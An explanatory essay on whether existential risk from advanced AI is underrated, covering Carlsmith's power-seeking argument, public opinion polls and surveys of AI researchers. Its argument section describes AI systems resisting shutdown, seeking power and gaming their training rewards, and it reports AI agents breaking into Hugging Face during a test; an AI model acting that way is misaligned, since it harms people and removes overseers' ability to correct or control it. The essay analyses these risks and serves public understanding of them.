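# Is existential risk from advanced AI underrated, and why do some people disregard it?

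## What would it mean for the risk to be underrated?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it for decades, and since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have also warned of it. Some people think the risk gets far too little belief, attention or money given what is at stake. Others think it is improbable, remote, or less pressing than the harm AI already does. Much of the disagreement is about the facts of AI, but some of it arises because words such as "underrated" are vague.

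### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined existential risks as threats that could wipe humanity out or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". Under the second half of that definition, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, would count even if people survived it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents now use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction alone. Bostrom's broader meaning fits the argument about AI better, because the best-known version of that argument ends with humans losing control of their future, which might or might not kill them.

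AI could lead to such an outcome by two main routes. One is misuse or accident, such as somebody using AI to make a weapon of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines look for toxic molecules instead, and obtained thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop them. Most of the literature concerns loss of control, and much of it assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

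Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, though not necessarily something dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the risk argument, gives the example of a misaligned system that nobody would need to worry about, one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026).

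P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and spread widely in 2023. Two people's figures are comparable only if both people mean the same outcome, period and conditions, and often they do not. One person can also give more than one figure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave several in April 2023: about 50% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that building it leads to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that it fell to 10–20% once he allowed for the views of others.

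### The argument in five steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the loss-of-control argument as a chain of six premises, so that readers could see which link they doubted. With the first two merged, it runs as follows:

1. Developers become able, at a cost they can bear, to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems make and carry out plans, and they model accurately what power over people would bring them. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
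2. Building such a system so that it never seeks power in unintended ways proves much harder than building one that sometimes would, but that looks attractive enough to deploy anyway.
3. Some deployed systems do seek power in ways nobody intended, and cause enormous damage. Carlsmith's threshold is more than $1 trillion.
4. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
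5. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Step 2 rests partly on how hard it is to specify a goal. Developers cannot write down everything they value, so in training they reward a stand-in for it, and a system can earn that reward without achieving the real aim. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These agents were simple and did no damage, but proponents think the same faults would matter a great deal in a system that could outplan its makers.

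The reasoning behind step 3 is called instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate goals help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that is. These include staying switched on, acquiring resources, improving its own abilities and keeping its goals unchanged. A system does not need malice to resist being turned off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup, whereas a capable power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

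Some versions of the argument add an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In his scenario, a machine good enough at designing machines improves itself, the improved machine improves itself faster, and humans soon fall far behind. Carlsmith's version relies less on such a sudden jump.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the premises' conditional probabilities. Small disagreements about each premise therefore compound: giving each of the five an 80% chance yields about 33%, while giving each 50% yields about 3%. Carlsmith arrived at roughly 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Those figures cover only this kind of catastrophe before 2070, so the risks from misuse and from later years would add to them. Skeptics have disputed nearly every premise, and Thorstad focuses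 on the step from "power is useful to many systems" to "systems will seek it on a catastrophic scale".

### How the argument reached the public

Writers have called existential risk neglected for as long as the concept has existed. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that some of the gravest threats had gone "almost unrecognized". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case about AI to general readers. It argued that a machine much smarter than people would be very hard to control, and that even a harmless-sounding goal could end badly. For example, a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paper clips would take resources from everything else, then fight the people who tried to stop it. The book reached the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk endorsed its warning. Reviewers who respected the argument still tended to treat superintelligence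 as distant, at a time when machines were intelligent only in narrow ways.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

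Hundreds of people signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. It also listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), the computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu had also signed, but Meta's leaders had not. The one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how people who agreed on little else could all sign it. A signature therefore shows only that the signer wanted the risk treated as a priority, not how likely he or she thought it was.

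International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 gave safety a prominent place, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

That September, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the case in its most extreme form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that engineers grow an AI model, much like a plant, rather than designing its behaviour part by part. Engineers automatically adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the model ends up with motives they did not choose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare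 this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that an AI with equally odd wants and far greater abilities than ours would clear humans out of its way, as humans clear orangutans from land they want to farm.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world must stop before anyone builds superintelligence. Their book became a bestseller, and reviews ranged from alarm to ridicule. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it thoughtful and deeply flawed, and wrote that the situation was worrying but not nearly as worrying as the book suggested. By 2025 the public could hear estimates from Carlsmith's one in ten to near certainty, and "taking the risk seriously" no longer meant a single position.

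### Three claims inside one word

A person who calls the risk underrated may mean that people assign it too low a probability. Showing this requires specifying the event, measuring how likely some group thinks it is, and arguing independently that the true probability is higher. The last step is the hardest. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the probability can't be estimated from past frequencies, and the argument has to rely on multi-step arguments like Carlsmith's, evidence from present AI systems, or the judgement of experts who may be wrong. The answer may also differ by group, since voters could underestimate a danger that AI researchers overestimate.

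"Underrated" may instead mean that the risk gets too little attention. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* calls for more awareness, noting in its abstract that public discussion of AI often raises concerns but seldom existential ones. Counting mentions can't show by itself that the risk gets too little attention. Newspapers and parliaments have limited time, so we have to ask how much attention the risk gets compared with other dangers of similar expected harm, and whether more would lead to better decisions. The 2023 statement made a rough comparison by placing AI risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't rank them.

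Whether the risk gets too few resources depends on what the next dollar or worker would achieve. Economists and philanthropists usually estimate this with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose another $1 billion of safety research would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in ten thousand. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $1,250 each. Now suppose that nobody knows what research would help, or that other funders have already paid for all the good projects. The same $1 billion would then save nobody, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. This is why people who choose between causes ask about neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. Carlsmith's report explicitly sets aside which interventions are available and how they compare with other work, so a reader could accept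 every probability in it and still not know whether to give money.

One of these claims can therefore be true while another is false. A woman may put the risk at 10%, well within the range that worried experts give, and never read about it, vote on it or donate to reduce it. Her estimate may be sound even though she gives the risk far too little attention. Film audiences, conversely, have given murderous machines a great deal of attention without believing in them. Someone else may think the risk is no higher than 1% and still hold that a 1% chance of extinction deserves many times the present spending.

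The AI industry is a harder case. AI Frontiers notes that leading figures express concern about extinction while their companies keep racing one another. The race suggests that they aren't acting on their concern, but doesn't prove it, since an executive may think that a careful company in the lead lowers the risk. To judge, we would need to know what the company gives up for safety.

### Four kinds of disregard

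An observer sees only that people who disregard the risk do nothing about it. At least four states of mind can lead to this inaction, and one person may pass through several of them.

Disbelief is the most straightforward reason people disregard the risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the probability below 0.01% in 2024, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Assessing this kind of doubt means identifying which step of the argument the doubter rejects and testing their reason against evidence about AI itself. If the reason holds up, the doubter is not neglecting anything.

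Other people accept the risk but give priority to other problems. The Brookings commentary accepts that misalignment is a real problem and that existential risk must eventually be faced, but recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. That ranking depends on how soon each problem will cause harm, how much good further work would do, and how many people are already working on it, so a p(doom) estimate would not settle it. Such rankings can also go out of date. The commentary relied heavily on the view that general intelligence was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. AI's progress since July 2025 has overtaken that view, so defending the same ranking now would require new grounds.

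Avoidance is harder to detect, because people who avoid a subject may have no settled opinion to report. If a survey asks them for a number, they may make one up on the spot. Their behaviour is a better guide. An investigator could test whether people turn down information about the risk that they would accept about a milder threat, and whether they engage more readily when offered something useful to do. Without a comparison of this kind, the investigator cannot tell avoidance from boredom or unawareness of the problem.

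The last kind is worry that people keep to themselves. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement partly because, as it wrote in the preamble, voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult. The list of names was meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared the concern. In the technical sense, common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. That same month, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Most people who worry are not famous and cannot easily leave their jobs. If enough of them stay quiet, each may take the others' silence for unconcern, an error that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. An anonymous poll can uncover the worry, but to detect the error, an investigator must also ask all the respondents how worried they think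 the others are and compare the two sets of answers.

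## How much attention does the risk get from the public, the press and politicians?

In autumn 2026 nearly three-quarters of American adults told a pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At about the same time, only one in a hundred mentioned technology of any kind when the polling company Gallup asked them to name the country's most important problem. The first poll measured how people respond when asked about the danger, while Gallup's question measured salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about unprompted or act on.

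### The warnings of September 2026

Much of the newest polling took place during or just after a month of unusually public alarm. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR published an investigation of the break-in in August. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also quotes the claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the risk at more than 10% within a decade.

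Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay asking the leading US AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Amodei and Altman had both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it named no policy.

Politicians took opposite sides. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill on AI. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Two days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

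### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet POLITICO on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

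Some headlines overstated the answers. A person who rates a risk as moderate may not be terrified of it, or even fear it much, and without the moderate group the figure falls to 37%. The question, as reported, was also about what AI *could* do, so some of the 17% who answered "almost certain" may have meant that AI will be able to destroy humanity, not that it will do so.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found a higher figure. In it, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Because the wording is only "could potentially", people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider very unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned are probably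 a better guide to serious worry, and that share is close to the 37% in POLITICO's poll who saw at least a significant risk.

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who chose misuse may still take existential risk seriously, because misuse can be existential too. But "harm to humanity" could also mean surveillance or propaganda, so we can't tell how many of the 52% had extinction in mind. The answers do suggest that loss of control is not the public's main fear. Still, when asked about it separately, most Americans said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026).

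Polls show that Americans want caution, but differ on how much. When POLITICO gave respondents two positions, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Much of the support for a pause in POLITICO's poll therefore probably came from people who would settle for a slower pace. In early October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The most popular measure was making AI companies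 meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, which 86% of Quinnipiac's sample supported.

Concern was already at this level in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release and eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all.

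Since then, liberals have become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the concerned share of liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in autumn 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Other September polls found the same divide, though its size varied. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll for *The Economist* of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. POLITICO found a smaller gap when it asked about the destruction of humanity, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. Those who called it "almost certain" were evenly split between the two groups.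 So far, most Trump voters reject the view he expressed in his "hoax" remark. The remark could widen the gap from here, but it cannot explain a divergence that YouGov measured over three years.

In POLITICO's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

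### Britain and other countries

British opinion looked much the same even before the September warnings. In December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat), while 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. A "threat to humanity" is vaguer than extinction, so the close match with Quinnipiac's 73% may be partly coincidence. Fewer Britons than Americans chose "very concerned", which suggests slightly milder worry. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern had grown.

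A British survey series asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence rose from 5% in 2016 to about 17% by 2023, mostly in one sudden ten-point jump (YouGov, 2023). Many more people still chose nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%).

Elsewhere there is little evidence, and it shows more about how much the risk is on people's minds than about how much they fear it. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas what their own country's most pressing problem was. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety.

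### Worry without priority

The sharpest measurement of the gap between believing in the risk and prioritising it comes from a poll that asked the same people about both. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Some 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% said extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

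Subtracting one figure from the other gives about 2 in 27 voters who thought extinction likely and also made AI a top issue, or roughly one in fourteen. Among the remaining voters, it was about 4 in 73, or one in eighteen. Given rounding, those rates are almost the same, so voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

A voter who can pick only two issues may care a good deal about AI and still choose prices and healthcare, so it is too strong to say that these voters don't care. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent it. But someone who firmly expected AI to kill everyone within a few decades would have an obvious reason to rank it highly, so many of the 27% probably hold the belief loosely or first considered it when the pollster asked.

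Gallup's long-running question avoids that problem by offering no list of answers. Interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For the July 2026 edition, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points. Too few mentioned the advancement of computers or technology for Gallup to report even 1%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists the share at 1% in both August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation or the cost of living.

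Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted some answers about AI under other categories. Someone worried about losing work to AI might be counted under unemployment, for example. But even if every answer that Gallup filed in September under technology, unemployment and "other non-economic" problems had been about AI, the total would be only 7%, and most of those answers would still not have been about extinction.

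Climate change is also said to threaten the species, yet environment, pollution and climate change together scored only 1% on this question in September, after decades of campaigning and press coverage. People seem to answer with problems that already affect them or that dominate the week's politics. A score of 1% is therefore weak evidence that Americans have considered AI risk and dismissed it, though it is good evidence that they are not putting much pressure on politicians about it.

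### Why the figures differ so much

The percentages fall steadily as pollsters prompt respondents less. The polls below come from different years and two countries, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Poll | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Said how concerned they were that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
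| POLITICO, in The Express Tribune, US, September 2026 | Graded the risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | Said whether AI was likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes of extinction from a list | About 17% picked AI |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 (described below) | Named three causes of extinction unaided | 9% named AI |
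| The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | Gave their top two political issues | 6% included AI |
| Gallup, US, September 2026 | Named the country's most important problem unaided | 1% for all technology |

The questions at the top of the table ask people about a danger the pollster has just described, and many people will express some concern about almost any danger presented that way. In an earlier US poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in turn. Respondents rated AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity in 44% of cases, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 36% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents gave this answer about aliens, part of AI's 44% probably also reflects the question format.

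Naming AI also seems to increase concern. In about March 2026 YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have produced at least as much concern as one about AI, but YouGov had found 46% worried about AI in 2023. Either concern fell over those three years, which no other poll suggests, or people worry more about a vivid, named danger than about an abstract one that includes it.

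Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It asked them to write down, without prompting, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, the researchers estimated that 9% of adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. An earlier, smaller project by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked a similar open question. AI appeared in about 7% of American answers and 11% of Dutch ones.

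The 9% who named AI unprompted is about half the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list, whereas climate change scored higher unprompted (58%) than on the list (38%). Rethink Priorities notes that most of its respondents gave three answers while YouGov's seem to have picked about two, which should have raised every unprompted figure, yet the figure for AI was lower. It suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that goes away when the list makes AI look like a normal answer. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, the open question undercounts people who worry about AI.

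The limit of three answers can also make a group appear more worried about AI simply because it worries less about something else. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than other voters, which surprised the researchers because the party had not raised the subject in its manifesto. The researchers advise caution, since Reform voters rarely named climate change and so had room for a less obvious answer.

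If a pollster's fixed list of national issues omits AI or folds it into "technology", the results show only how people rank the listed options, not whether anyone would have named AI. Gallup's question is stronger evidence of low salience because respondents could give any answer. But Gallup asks about "this country today", so a respondent who thinks AI may kill everyone in 2045 could sensibly answer with inflation.

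None of these questions asks for a probability, but Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for one. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median is in the same range as Carlsmith's "more than 10%". If it reflects what people believe, it is hard to argue that the typical American rates the danger far too low. However, the wide gap between the median and the most common answer suggests that many people may have picked a number on the spot.

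### Did the attention last?

News organisations clearly noticed the September warnings. Between 16 September and 8 October, POLITICO, CBS News, *The Economist* and the Associated Press each published or sponsored polling on AI. The number of polls is only a crude measure of press interest. Editors commission polls about subjects already in the news, and counting polls doesn't measure how many articles ran or how much of their space went to extinction instead of jobs, schools and data centres.

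The measure of public opinion that matters most for politics did not change in September. Gallup recorded technology at 1%, the same as in April and August. However, its interviews began on September 1, so some took place too early to reflect the warnings, which may still have a delayed effect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

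General unease about AI persisted into November. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found more negative than positive answers in each of five recent surveys. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer whenever a survey offers one, which shrinks the positive group in particular. However, these surveys measure general mood, and someone can be more concerned than excited because of a threatened job or a child's homework without ever thinking about extinction.

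Politicians kept returning to the subject through the autumn, and Trump's tone changed within three weeks of the "hoax" remark. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). In a speech on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). He had moved from denying the danger to acknowledging one, but had not accepted the binding rules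 that most worried experts want.

Congress produced more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major ones that members had put forward by early December for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law. Drafting such bills takes staff time and political effort, so they are better evidence of attention than speeches, though members can propose a bill without expecting it to pass.

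### From worry to action

People can tell a pollster they are worried about AI without doing anything about it, and the available evidence suggests that few make sacrifices because of that worry. Coxon gave up a job, but very few people could do the same. For most adults the easiest real commitment is a vote, and The Argument's poll implies that only about 2% of registered voters both expected extinction from AI and ranked AI among their top two issues.

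Protest turnout would understate how many people are worried, because most people who sincerely worry about something never march about it. Quinnipiac's 38% who were very concerned correspond to roughly 100 million American adults, so even an enormous march of 100,000 would include only one in a thousand of them. Small protests are compatible with widespread fear, but they leave politicians without a visible reason to act on it.

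The editors and analysts at The Argument expect the gap to close suddenly if it closes at all. Lakshya Jain, who directs its political data, compares AI with abortion. Polls had found that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much political damage Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. On this view, voters treat AI's dangers as theoretical until AI affects their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI had already affected most.

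The idea got a small test in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards, the technology share in Gallup's poll went from below 1% to 1%, a change far too small to distinguish from chance. But the break-in harmed hardly anyone outside the industry, whereas the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of people at once. If voters respond only to harm on that scale, public pressure could come too late to help, because the worst AI disaster would be irreversible.

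## How worried are AI researchers, and what separates the worried from the unworried?

The typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. Leaders in AI safety put it several times higher, and forecasters with good track records have put it far lower. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about what AI is and how fast it will advance. The rest comes from whom the survey organisers invited, who replied, and how the questions were worded.

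### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that first surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. Nearly all of them considered a general question about how likely each of five long-run outcomes for humanity is, assuming that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability given for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

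Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two of the questions and 10% for the third. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three questions.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those asked about people's concerns over future AI, 55% attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

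Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ* in October 2025, so the 2023 answers remain the usual benchmark, even though AI has changed a great deal since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models, whose median was 10%. Language models learn from human writing, so their answers are not an independent check on human opinion.

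### Wording, skew and missing answers

One of the direct questions in 2023 was about AI advances in general causing human extinction or disempowerment, and another was about human inability to control AI causing it. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, even though the second outcome can't be more probable, since losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. The answers differed less than the medians did. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share reaches half.

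Other wording effects are much larger. Researchers gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but not until 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment on college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw example odds for other rare events gave much lower figures. A researcher who writes 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", though training in mathematics probably makes AI researchers less suggestible than the graduates.

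The choice between median and mean matters because the answers are skewed. For the question about AI advances in general, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the higher mean reflects a minority who are very worried.

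Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so the results could be too high if worried people were more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question. At least one critic declined the survey after reading the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he did so because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

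Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts cannot account for that figure.

The survey may also have missed critics who never started it. A tiny informal poll suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though Grace thinks that figure is too high. Even if it is right and all of those people would have answered zero, about 53% of all the researchers contacted would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of those who answered, and the median would stay at 5%. This assumes that the other non-respondents think like the respondents.

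### Newer surveys and panels

A larger survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts result. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. Only 3.4% of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

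O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. But their open question measures which worries come to mind first, much as Gallup's does for the public. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Answers were also so scattered that existential risk got about a third as many mentions as the most common worry. The two surveys are compatible because many researchers think the risk is real, even though few think of it first.

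The most careful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. AI Impacts estimated that respondents to its own survey took a median of 16 minutes.

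In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

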